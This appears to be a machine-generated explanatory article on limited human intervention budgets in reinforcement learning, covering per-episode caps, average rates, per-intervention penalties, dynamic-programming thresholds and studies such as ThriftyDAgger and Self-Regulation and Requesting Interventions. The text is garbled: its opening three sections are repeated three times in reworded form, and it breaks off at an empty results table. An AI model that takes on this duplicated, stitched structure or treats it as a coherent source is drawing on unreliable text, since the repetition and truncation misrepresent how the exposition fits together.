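# Limited human intervention in reinforcement learning: spending a fixed budget of corrections across an episode

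## What is a fixed intervention budget, and why impose one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. This is often slow, and on a physical machine it is also expensive. In many systems, a person (or a program standing in for one) therefore watches the agent and occasionally replaces its action with a better one. A fixed intervention budget limits how often this overseer may do so, so the overseer must choose when to intervene.

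### One robot, thirty steps, two takeovers

Suppose a robot arm assembles a small gearbox. One attempt, from the loose parts to a finished gearbox or a failure, is an episode. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, a limit called the horizon, $T$. At each step $t$ the robot receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$ (joint angles, a camera image), and performs an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The action changes the state and yields a reward $r_t$, which in this example is 1 at the step that completes the gearbox and 0 at every other step. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to raise the average total reward per episode, which in this example is the success rate.

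Many algorithms learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the estimates are accurate, the agent does best to take the action with the highest value. Early estimates are poor, so the agent also explores by occasionally trying a random action. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, observed that ordinary Q-function algorithms can use an overseer's action with little modification, because they can treat it as lucky exploration. Q-values also give a first idea of where help might matter. It matters little in states where all the actions have nearly the same value, and more in critical states, where the choice strongly affects whether the episode succeeds.

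An intervention is an occasion on which the overseer replaces or blocks the robot's action, and the correction is the action supplied instead. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the overseer intervenes at step $t$ and 0 if not. A budget of $B$ interventions per episode is then the condition

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_T \le B.$$

With $T = 30$ and $B = 2$, the person could use both interventions on any of 435 pairs of steps. The budget is an upper limit, so the person may also use one or none.

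The formula counts steps, but the unit is a convention. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) count requests in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*. Their agent searches a building for an object and may ask an advisor for directions a limited number of times. Each answer describes the next $k$ actions, so a budget of $B$ requests covers $B \times k$ steps. Likewise, a person who takes over the robot's controls for ten steps has made one intervention or ten, depending on the unit, and neither count includes the time spent watching.

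### Caps, rates and prices

If the robot trains for 100 episodes with a cap of two interventions per episode, the person can intervene at most 200 times in all, and unused interventions do not carry over to later episodes. Nguyen and colleagues chose this kind of cap because more requests bring more success, so it is impossible to maximise success and minimise requests at the same time. They fix the number of requests according to the user's preferences and then maximise success. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of cap for an agent built from a large language model. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, they allow the agent to ask the user one to three questions in each customer-service task. After the last one, the system refuses further optional questions and the agent continues without an answer.

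A cap of 200 over the whole of training is looser. The person could control every step of the first six episodes and most of the seventh, then stop. Torrey and Taylor used this kind of cap in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, over 1,000 training episodes. Some students did best when the teacher gave most of the advice within ten episodes, and others when it was spread over a hundred. A cap of one per episode would have allowed the same total and ruled out both schedules. But under a cap on the total, the help eventually runs out, whereas a cap per episode still allows help in the ten-thousandth episode.

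An average rate does not limit interventions in any single episode. If a person may intervene on one step in fifteen on average, they can take over five times in a disastrous episode as long as they intervene less in others. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess in which the machine overrides the human, defines its budget this way, as the largest expected fraction of steps that the machine may override. A system can also easily miss its target rate. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a program that calls a human supervisor when a robot's state looks unfamiliar or when success looks unlikely. With a target of 1% of steps, it called on 1.15% of steps because the state looked unfamiliar and on 0.79% because success looked unlikely. The paper compares each figure with the target separately, but together they come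 to about 1.9%, nearly twice the target.

The remaining option is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the total reward for every intervention. Intervening is then right whenever the expected gain exceeds $\lambda$, even if that means ten takeovers in one episode. The penalty also rules out trivial corrections near the end of an episode, which are worth making under a cap because any remaining interventions would otherwise go unused.

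Setting a penalty per request is closely related to limiting the average rate of requests. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) starts with a penalty, computes the expected number of requests, and adjusts the penalty until that number matches the budget. Because the match holds only in expectation, a single episode can still exceed the budget. Penalties and average rates are therefore soft budgets, while a hard budget is one that no episode ever exceeds.

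To enforce a hard budget, a program usually counts the interventions left and includes that count in the state, since the right choice at step 12 may depend on whether two remain or one. *Timing is Everything* (2022) does this and attaches a large penalty to any intervention after the count reaches zero. *Learning to Trust* (2025) also keeps a count, but it deducts some reward each time the agent requests a suggestion and doesn't let the agent ask once the count reaches zero. This seems to me the most natural interpretation of what a busy person wants, which is an absolute limit and no trivial requests within it.

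## What is a fixed intervention budget, and why impose one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. This is often slow, and on a physical machine it is also expensive. So in many systems, a person or a program standing in for one watches the agent and occasionally replaces its action with a better one. A fixed intervention budget limits how often this overseer may do this, so the overseer has to choose when to intervene.

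### One robot, thirty steps, two takeovers

Suppose a robot arm is learning to assemble a small gearbox. An episode is one attempt, which starts with loose parts and ends with a complete gearbox or a failure. Each episode lasts at most $T$ steps, where $T$ is called the horizon and is 30 here. At each step $t$, the robot receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$ (joint angles, a camera image), and performs an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The action changes the state and yields a reward $r_t$, which here is 1 at the step that completes the gearbox and 0 at every other step. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the average total reward per episode, which in this example equals the success rate.

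Many algorithms learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the estimates are accurate, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest value. Early estimates are poor, so the agent also explores by occasionally trying a random action. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, observed that ordinary Q-learning algorithms can take in an overseer's action with little modification, because they can treat it as lucky exploration. Q-values also give a first idea of where help might matter. It matters little in states where all the actions have nearly the same value, and more in critical states, where the choice strongly affects whether the episode succeeds.

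An intervention is an occasion on which the overseer replaces or blocks the robot's action, and the correction is the action that the overseer supplies. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the overseer intervenes at step $t$ and 0 if not. A budget of $B$ interventions per episode is then the condition

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_T \le B.$$

In an episode of $T = 30$ steps with a budget of $B = 2$ interventions, the person can intervene at any of 435 pairs of steps, at a single step, or not at all.

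The formula counts steps, but the choice of unit is a convention. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) counts requests. Its agent searches a building for an object and may ask an advisor for directions a limited number of times. Each answer describes the next $k$ actions, so a budget of $B$ requests covers $B \times k$ steps. Likewise, if a person takes over a robot's controls for ten steps, that can count as one intervention or ten. Neither count includes the time the person spends watching.

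### Caps, rates and prices

If a robot trains for 100 episodes, a cap of two interventions per episode lets the person intervene at most 200 times in all, and unused interventions do not carry over to the next episode. Nguyen and colleagues chose this kind of cap because more requests bring more success, so an agent cannot maximise success and minimise requests at the same time. They therefore fix the number of requests and maximise success. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cap to an agent built from a large language model, which may ask the user one to three questions in each customer-service task. After the last question, the system refuses further optional ones and the agent continues without an answer.

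A cap of 200 over the whole of training is looser. The person could control every step of the first six episodes and most of the seventh, then never intervene again. Torrey and Taylor set this kind of limit in the arcade game Pac-Man. Their teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, over a training run of 1,000 episodes. Some students did best when the teacher gave most of the advice within ten episodes, while one of the best schedules for others stretched over a hundred. A cap of one per episode would have allowed the same total and ruled out both schedules. But under a cap on the total, help eventually runs out, whereas a cap per episode allows as much help in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first.

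An average rate does not limit the number of interventions in any single episode. If the person may intervene on one step in fifteen on average, five takeovers in a disastrous episode are acceptable as long as episodes with fewer takeovers bring the average back down. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess in which the machine overrides the human, defines its budget this way, as the largest expected fraction of steps that the machine may override. Target rates are also easy to miss. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a program that calls a human supervisor when a robot's state looks unfamiliar or when success looks unlikely. With a target of 1% of steps, it called because of unfamiliarity on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues compare each figure with the target separately, but together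 they come to about 1.9%, nearly twice the target.

The remaining option is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the total reward for every intervention. Intervening is then right whenever the expected gain exceeds $\lambda$, even if that means ten takeovers in one episode. A cap makes even a trivial correction worthwhile near the end of an episode, when a leftover intervention would otherwise go unused, but a penalty rules it out.

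Penalizing each request is closely related to limiting the average request rate. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) starts with a penalty per request, computes the expected number of requests, and adjusts the penalty if that number does not fit the budget. The budget is met only in expectation, so a single episode can exceed it. Penalties and average rates are therefore soft budgets, while a hard budget is one that no episode ever exceeds.

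A program can enforce a hard budget by including the number of interventions left in the state, since the right choice at step 12 may depend on whether two remain or one. *Timing is Everything* (2022) does this and applies a large penalty to any intervention after the count reaches zero. *Learning to Trust* (2025) also keeps a count, but deducts some reward each time the agent requests a suggestion and removes the option to ask when the count reaches zero. This combination would suit a busy person because it limits the total number of requests and discourages trivial ones.

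### Success with help and success without it

Assisted performance is how well the robot does while a person can still intervene, and autonomous performance is how well the trained robot does when nobody can. Assisted performance matters to a factory that always has someone at the line, while autonomous performance matters to a manufacturer that ships the robot to distant customers. The best way to use the same two takeovers can depend on which kind of performance matters.

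Suppose that only three of the thirty steps are critical: gripping the gear at step 4, threading the shaft at step 17 and pressing on the cover at step 28. At the start the robot gets them right 80%, 50% and 50% of the time, and an error at any of them ruins the gearbox. A correction always gets the step right. Corrections also teach, but unevenly. Over a long training run they raise the robot's own success at step 4 to 100% and at step 17 to 90%. At step 28 they change nothing, because the gripper hides the cover from the camera and the robot cannot tell which of the person's movements the situation calls for. Multiplying the chances gives these success rates:

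| Steps corrected in every episode | With the person present | Alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 28 | 80% | 36% |
| 4 and 17 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 and 28 | 50% | 25% |

If the goal is to finish as many gearboxes as possible today, the person should leave step 4 to the robot, which usually manages it, and correct the two steps that it fails about half the time. If the goal is a robot that works alone, the person should correct step 4 instead of step 28, although this will ruin many more gearboxes during training.

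Hoque and colleagues measured a robot's performance with and without human help on a simulated task in which it grasps a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Their robot learns by copying the person's actions and receives no rewards, but both measures also apply to reinforcement learning. The ranking of two earlier methods for deciding when to call the supervisor, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, depended on the measure. The robot trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24 of 100 trials alone and 17 of 20 with help, while the one trained with LazyDAgger succeeded in 48 of 100 alone and 11 of 20 with help. I would not draw strong conclusions from this reversal.

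## What is a fixed intervention budget, and why impose one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. This is often slow, and on a physical machine it is also expensive. In many systems, therefore, a person, or a second program standing in for one, watches the agent and occasionally replaces its action with a better one. A fixed intervention budget limits how often this overseer can step in, so the overseer has to choose when to do it.

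### One robot, thirty steps, two takeovers

Suppose a robot arm assembles a small gearbox. An episode is one attempt, from the loose parts to a complete gearbox or a failure. It lasts at most 30 steps, and this maximum is the horizon, $T$. At each step $t$, the robot receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$ (joint angles, a camera image), and performs an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The action changes the state and yields a reward $r_t$, which in this example is 1 at the step that completes the gearbox and 0 at every other step. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the average total reward per episode, which with this reward equals the success rate.

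Many algorithms learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the estimates are accurate, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest value. Early estimates are poor, so it also explores by occasionally trying a random action. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, observed that ordinary algorithms of this kind need little modification to learn from an overseer's action, because they can treat it as lucky exploration. Q-values also give a first idea of where help might matter. Any action will do in a state where all of them have nearly the same value, but in a critical state the choice strongly affects whether the episode succeeds.

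An intervention is an occasion on which the overseer replaces or blocks the robot's action, and the correction is the action that the overseer supplies. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the overseer intervenes at step $t$ and 0 if not. A budget of $B$ interventions per episode is then the condition

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_T \le B.$$

With $T = 30$ and $B = 2$, the person could use both interventions on any of 435 pairs of steps, or use only one or none.

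The formula counts steps, but the unit is a convention. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) counts requests. Its agent searches a building for an object and may ask an advisor for directions a limited number of times. Each answer describes the next $k$ actions, so a budget of $B$ requests covers $B \times k$ steps. Similarly, if a person takes over a robot's controls for ten steps, that can count as one intervention or ten. Neither count includes the time the person spends watching.

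### Caps, rates and prices

If the robot trains for 100 episodes, a cap of two interventions per episode lets the person intervene at most 200 times in total, and unused interventions do not carry over to the next episode. Nguyen and colleagues chose this kind of cap because more requests bring more success, so it is impossible to maximise success and minimise requests at the same time. They fix the number of requests and then maximise success. The same kind of cap appears in current work on agents built from large language models. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) allows such an agent to ask the user one to three questions in each customer-service task. After the last one, the system refuses further optional questions and the agent continues without an answer.

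A cap of 200 over the whole of training is looser. The person could control every step of the first six episodes and most of the seventh, but none after that. Torrey and Taylor set this kind of limit in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the teacher had 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, for a training run of 1,000 episodes. Some students did best when the teacher gave most of the advice within ten episodes, while for others one of the best schedules spread it over a hundred. A cap of one per episode would have allowed the same total and ruled out both schedules. But a budget for the whole of training eventually runs out, while a cap per episode allows as much help in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first.

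An average rate does not limit interventions in any single episode. If the person may intervene on one step in fifteen on average, five takeovers in a disastrous episode are acceptable if quieter episodes make up for them. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess in which the machine overrides the human, defines its budget this way, as the largest expected fraction of steps that the machine may override. A program can also easily miss its target rate. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built a program that calls a human supervisor when a robot's state looks unfamiliar or when success looks unlikely. With a target of 1% of steps, it called because of unfamiliarity on 1.15% of steps and because success looked unlikely on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues compare each figure with the target separately, but together they come to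 about 1.9%, nearly twice the target.

The remaining option is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the total reward for every intervention, so that intervening is right whenever the expected gain exceeds $\lambda$. This permits ten takeovers in one episode if each gains enough. It also rules out trivial corrections near the end of an episode, which a cap encourages because an intervention left over at that point has no other use.

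Prices and average rates are closely related. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) starts with a price per request, computes the expected number of requests at that price, and adjusts the price if that number does not fit the budget. The number of requests fits the budget only in expectation, so prices and average rates are soft budgets. A hard budget is one that no episode ever exceeds.

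A program can enforce a hard budget by counting the interventions left and including that count in the state, since the right choice at step 12 may depend on whether one or two remain. *Timing is Everything* (2022) does this and applies a large penalty to any intervention after the count reaches zero. *Learning to Trust* (2025) also uses a counter, but it reduces the agent's reward each time the agent requests a suggestion and blocks further requests once the count reaches zero. This combination would suit a busy person because the counter limits the total number of requests and the lost reward discourages trivial ones.

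### Success with help and success without it

Assisted performance is how well the robot does while the person can still intervene, which is what matters to a factory with someone always at the line. A manufacturer that ships the robot to distant customers cares instead about autonomous performance, which is how well the trained robot does when nobody can intervene. The best way to use the two takeovers can depend on which kind of performance matters.

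Suppose that only three of the thirty steps are critical: gripping the gear at step 4, threading the shaft at step 17 and pressing on the cover at step 28. At the start the robot gets them right 80%, 50% and 50% of the time, and an error at any of them ruins the gearbox. A correction always gets the step right. Corrections also teach, but unevenly. Over a long training run they raise the robot's own success at step 4 to 100% and at step 17 to 90%. At step 28 they change nothing, because the gripper hides the cover from the camera and the robot cannot tell which of the person's movements the situation calls for. Multiplying the chances gives these success rates:

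| Steps corrected in every episode | With the person present | Alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 28 | 80% | 36% |
| 4 and 17 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 and 28 | 50% | 25% |

To finish as many gearboxes as possible today, the person should leave step 4 to the robot, which usually gets it right, and correct the two steps where it succeeds about half the time. To train a robot that can work alone, the person should instead correct step 4 and leave step 28 uncorrected, although this ruins many more gearboxes during training.

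Hoque and colleagues measured performance with and without help on a simulated task in which a robot grasps a ring and threads it over a cylinder. (Their robot learns by copying the person's actions and receives no rewards, but both measures also apply to reinforcement learning.) Of two earlier programs for deciding when to call the supervisor, LazyDAgger produced the better results alone, with 48 successes in 100 trials against SafeDAgger's 24. SafeDAgger produced the better results with help, with 17 successes in 20 trials against 11. This is weak evidence that the two aims conflict, because there were only 20 trials with help and SafeDAgger called the supervisor more often, about four times per successful episode against LazyDAgger's 1.7. The aims also don't always conflict, since ThriftyDAgger had the best result alone, 73 of 100, and succeeded in all 20 trials with help.

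A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent had help during the test. Torrey and Taylor measure autonomous performance by interrupting training every few episodes to run at least 30 evaluation episodes without teaching. Nguyen and colleagues keep the advisor available during the test. In unfamiliar buildings, their agent finds the object in 34.5% of attempts when it has learned when to ask for help, against 6.4% for an agent that never asks. The better agent had help in both training and testing, so the 34.5% doesn't measure how well it would do without the advisor.

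### Reasons for a limit

The simplest reason to impose a budget is that human attention is limited. Torrey and Taylor used a program as the teacher, and they wanted to spare the patience of human students whom such programs might one day teach. They added that some settings restrict communication between agents. In most later work, the human gives the help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the person's attention as a budget and requests feedback when learning stalls or gets worse. On a simulated cube-picking task, its method matched the success rate of constant feedback with about half as much feedback, although asking at random moments did about as well. *UniIntervene* (2026) attributes the main inefficiency in training real robots under supervision to slow, unproductive attempts more than to spectacular failures. It uses a learned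 model to detect stalling and correct it, so that people handle only the cases the model cannot resolve.

Limiting help reduces an agent's reward, but perhaps not by much. In tests with simulated users, Zhang and colleagues limited language-model agents to one to three questions per task. The agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, and the burden on the user, as scored by a language model, fell by 36–73%. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, so a cap of three would have affected only sessions with more questions than average.

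The case for a limit is stronger when one person serves several agents. Hoque and colleagues had ten participants look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With SafeDAgger, the robots called for help 22 times per session on average and completed 3 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they called 8 times and completed 9, and the participants found nearly twice as many pairs of cards. The two programs also differ in when they call, so the smaller number of calls doesn't explain the whole improvement. Fewer calls can still help, because each question can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this with several agents and one intermittently available person. A question stays pending until the person answers it, and a central controller chooses which question comes next.

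Torrey and Taylor suggest that too much advice might also hinder the student, if student and teacher differ enough. They tested pairs that perceived the game through different sets of features, expecting that advice might do harm, but no teacher had a negative effect. The conjecture remains open because every teacher in the experiment had a small budget, which prevents excessive advice. They also found that a teacher whose features limited it to about 2,600 points per game could still help a student capable of 3,800, but it did best to spend its advice quickly, before the student overtook it.

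### From asking for help to a cap per episode

Research on teachers for reinforcement learners goes back at least to Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) had the learner ask for advice whenever its confidence in a state was low. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, had the teacher decide when to advise, with a probability that fell as the student gained experience. They set no fixed total, but in a maze, a teacher that considered both its own confidence and the student's did as well as one that did not, with about a hundredth of the advice. A year later they fixed the amount of advice and compared rules for when to give it. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning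 Agents* (2017) made a finite budget part of the definition of a teaching task, and İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each learner in a team one budget for asking for advice and another for giving it. Caps per episode were in use by 2018, when Nguyen and colleagues gave their agent a new allowance of requests for each search. In 2026 Lee and Morgan varied the size of that cap.

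## How should the budget be spent if the value of each intervention were known?

If the person watching the gearbox robot knew, at every step, how likely the robot was to finish the gearbox with and without a correction, they could calculate when to intervene. The calculation that follows is for assisted performance, so it treats the robot's policy as fixed and ignores anything the robot might learn from the corrections.

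### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Let $V_t(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward the robot can still collect from step $t$ onwards if it is in state $s$ and the person has $b$ interventions left. If the person leaves the robot alone, its own action leads to some next state $s'$ and $b$ interventions remain. If the person intervenes, the correction leads to $s'$ and $b-1$ remain. The values of leaving it alone ($A$) and of helping ($H$) are

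$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(s',b) \mid \text{robot's own action}\right],$$

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(s',b-1) \mid \text{correction}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything left to chance. The person should intervene when $H \ge A$, and $V_t(s,b)$ is the larger of the two. When $b = 0$, only $A$ is available.

The values at step 12 depend on those at step 13, so one has to work backwards. There is no reward left to collect after step 30, so one can calculate the values at step 30 first, then those at step 29, and so on back to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table with one entry for each combination of step, state and remaining budget. A budget of two makes the table only three times as large as it would be with no budget, because the remaining budget can be zero, one or two. The main difficulty is the number of states,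 which is enormous if a state includes a camera image.

The person doesn't need to remember when they used the earlier interventions. *Timing is Everything* shows that once the state includes the number of interventions left, the best rule can depend on that enlarged state alone. *Saute RL* (2022) similarly adds to the state a counter for the remaining safety budget, a cap on the total cost of unsafe behaviour in an episode. The initial budget only sets the counter's starting value, so a policy trained with one budget can also work with others.

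Rearranging $H \ge A$ gives a more informative condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(s',b) \mid \text{correction}\right] - A \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s',b) - V_{t+1}(s',b-1) \mid \text{correction}\right].$$

The left side is the gain, meaning how much the intervention would improve the expected result if it used up no budget. The right side is the opportunity cost, meaning what the intervention would have been worth later in the episode. This is zero if the person has at least as many interventions left as steps, since they can then intervene at every remaining step.

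In the gearbox example, a positive gain is not enough reason to intervene. The robot gets its three critical steps right 80%, 50% and 50% of the time, and the person has two interventions. Correcting the grip at step 4 raises the chance of a good grip from 80% to 100%. If this didn't use up an intervention, the chance of finishing would also rise from 80% to 100%, because the person could still correct both later steps. But it leaves one intervention for two steps that each fail half the time, so the chance of finishing is only 50%. The gain is 20 percentage points and the opportunity cost is 50, so the person should wait. At step 17 the gain is 50 points, and the opportunity cost is zero because only one critical step remains after it.

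### Four steps with random gains

In a simpler problem, one can work out the whole rule by hand. Suppose an episode has four steps, and at each step the person sees how much an intervention would add to the total reward before deciding whether to use one. The gains are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Start with a budget of one. Let $W_n$ be the expected gain when $n$ steps remain and the intervention is still unused. At the last step the person should take whatever gain appears, so $W_1 = 0.5$. At any earlier step, waiting is worth $W_{n-1}$, so the person should intervene if the present gain is at least that large. Write $c$ for this threshold. The gain falls below $c$ with probability $c$, and then the person waits and expects to get $c$. It exceeds $c$ with probability $1-c$, and then it averages $(1+c)/2$. The expected result is

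$$c \cdot c + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1+c^2}{2}.$$

The formula is $W_n = (1 + W_{n-1}^2)/2$, which *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) credits to Moser (1956). Starting from $W_1 = 0.5$, it gives 0.625, 0.695 and 0.742. The thresholds at the four steps are therefore 0.695, 0.625, 0.5 and 0, and the expected gain is 0.742.

Always intervening at the first step would yield an average gain of 0.5. A person who could see all four gains in advance would pick the largest, which averages 0.8, so the rule achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement over always intervening at the first step. The rule also does well in longer episodes. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) studies the reverse problem of accepting as small a number as possible. Converted to gains, its bounds give an average of about 0.94 for thirty steps,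 compared with 0.97 with perfect foresight.

With two interventions, the person who intervenes now gets the present gain plus the value of having one intervention for the remaining steps. The threshold is therefore the difference between having two interventions and having one from the next step on. Write $W_n(b)$ for the expected gain with $n$ steps and $b$ interventions left, so that $W_n(1)$ is the old $W_n$. Then

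$$c = W_{n-1}(2) - W_{n-1}(1), \qquad W_n(2) = W_{n-1}(1) + \frac{1+c^2}{2}.$$

With two steps left, the person can correct both, so $W_2(2) = 1$. With three left, the threshold is $1 - 0.625 = 0.375$ and the value is $0.625 + 0.570 = 1.195$. With four left, the threshold is $1.195 - 0.695 = 0.5$ and the value is $0.695 + 0.625 = 1.320$.

| Step | Threshold with one intervention left | Threshold with two left |
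|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Using both interventions at once would yield 1.0, and perfect foresight would yield 1.4. The first intervention adds 0.742 to the expected total and the second adds 0.578, so a person with a larger budget should be less choosy about when to intervene.

### What the thresholds assume

The advantage over spending the budget immediately depends on the person seeing each gain before deciding whether to intervene. If they couldn't see the gains, every step would have an expected gain of 0.5, and no schedule would beat any other on average.

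The numbers are also correct only if the gains are independent and come from a known distribution. If gains came in clusters, a large one now would be a sign of more to come, and the person might do better to wait. Intervening must not change the later gains, the gains must be additive, and the person must know how many steps are left. The gearbox robot breaks several of these conditions. Its chances multiply rather than add, and a bad grip at step 4 ends the episode, so there are no later gains. Unlike the four thresholds, the full table of $V_t(s,b)$ can handle all this, provided the state records whatever matters for the future.

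The best timing also depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, in particular on how often exceptional gains occur. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study essentially the same problem for a caseworker in a homelessness service, who may override an algorithm's recommendation $K$ times in $T$ periods. The threshold in their model is again the value of keeping one more override for the future. They prove that multiplying all the gains by a constant does not change when the caseworker should act, because the thresholds grow by the same factor. In an example with five overrides and twenty periods, a distribution with rare, very large gains leads the caseworker to save most overrides for the final periods. With a thin-tailed distribution, in which gains far above the average are very rare, the caseworker spends the overrides almost evenly over time.

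The four-step problem shows the same effect if the uniform gains are replaced with exponential ones, where most gains are small and a few are several times the average. With one intervention, the first threshold is then 1.62 times the average gain, and the person intervenes at step 1 in 20% of episodes instead of 30%. Waiting also helps more, with an expected result 82% above that of using the intervention immediately, compared with 48% for uniform gains. This supports holding an intervention back for a robot that usually makes small errors but occasionally comes close to breaking something, provided the person recognises the dangerous moment in time.

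Pokharel and colleagues expect the rule to keep its form if the caseworker sees only a noisy signal of the gain. The threshold would then apply to the expected gain given the signal.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as problems get larger. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, several agents share one person's attention, and the number of possible plans for each period grows exponentially with the number of agents, so exact dynamic programming works only for a few agents. An alternative is to compute good schedules from recorded episodes and train a program to imitate them. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) does this for an agent with a limited budget for looking things up.

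### Replacing the count with a price

A soft budget that imposes a penalty $\lambda$ per intervention makes the calculation easier because there is no need to track how many interventions remain. In the four-step problem, the rule is to intervene whenever the gain exceeds $\lambda$. This threshold stays the same throughout the episode, whereas under a hard budget of one intervention it falls from 0.695 to 0.

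The right price is the one at which the expected number of interventions equals the budget. In the four-step problem the expected number is $4(1-\lambda)$, so an average of one intervention per episode requires a price of 0.75. The expected gain is then

$$4\int_{0.75}^{1} x\,dx = 0.875.$$

This beats the 0.742 expected under the hard budget, and even the 0.8 expected for a person with perfect foresight and a single intervention, because an average budget allows two or three large gains in one episode and none in the next. Each of the four steps triggers an intervention with probability 0.25, so 32% of episodes contain no intervention, 26% contain two or more, and about one in 256 contains four. With an average budget of two interventions per episode, the threshold for intervening is 0.5, the expected gain is 1.5 (against 1.320 for the hard budget), and 31% of episodes exceed the budget.

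If both are spent optimally, a soft budget does at least as well as a hard one with the same average number of interventions, because every schedule that respects the hard limit also respects the average. How much the overspending matters depends on the reason for the limit. If the person is paid by the hour, only the average matters. If they can attend to the robot at most once per gearbox, the soft budget requires more interventions than they can provide in more than a quarter of the episodes in this example. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same objection to limits on expected cost, which can hide frequent violations in individual cases.

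### Estimating the values from recorded runs

All of this assumes the values are known. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues estimate them from data and then search for a suitable penalty for each intervention. Their agent is a small language model (a three-billion-parameter version of Llama) that does household tasks in a simulated home by choosing text commands, such as going to a room and exploring it. The overseer is a better-trained model of the same size, and it chooses a single action in each intervention. In the harder of the two kinds of task, the agent gets ambiguous hints about where an object is, and a simulated person may have moved the object.

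The method has four parts:

1. **A success model.** Min and colleagues let the agent attempt many tasks, record whether each attempt succeeded, and train a language model to predict from a state how likely success is.
2. **A transition table.** They run the agent on 1,000 training tasks with interventions at random moments. The chance of an intervention at each step ranges from 0 to 100% across seven settings, with three runs of each. For every state they count which states followed with help and which without it.
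3. **A search over the price.** Success is worth 1 and each intervention costs $r$. For a given $r$, dynamic programming on the table finds the best decision in every recorded state, along with the expected number of interventions. If that number doesn't fit the budget, they change $r$ and repeat. This takes minutes and needs no new interventions, so one set of recordings serves for many budgets.
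4. **A trained helper.** The table contains only states from the training tasks. A further language model therefore learns to reproduce the table's decisions, and this model decides when to call for help on new tasks.

There seems to be an error in the rule for the third part. Let $\Delta p$ be the increase in the chance of success from asking for help now, and let $M_{\text{help}}$ and $M_{\text{alone}}$ be the expected numbers of interventions from now on with and without that help. The paper's own value equation implies that help is worthwhile when

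$$\Delta p > r\,(M_{\text{help}} - M_{\text{alone}}).$$

The printed rule instead multiplies each $M$ by the corresponding chance of success before subtracting. Suppose help would raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%, and no further help would follow in either case. Ignoring discounting, the correct rule calls for help only when $r$ is at most 0.2, while the printed rule calls for it when $r$ is as high as 0.5. If the experiments used the printed rule, the search over $r$ would partly hide the error, because it adjusts $r$ until the expected number of interventions fits the budget. But the rule could still rank the states wrongly, so the schedule might not be the best one for its budget.

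On the harder task, the trained helper came close to the success rate of constant help with about an eighth of the interventions:

| When the stronger model intervened | Interventions per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
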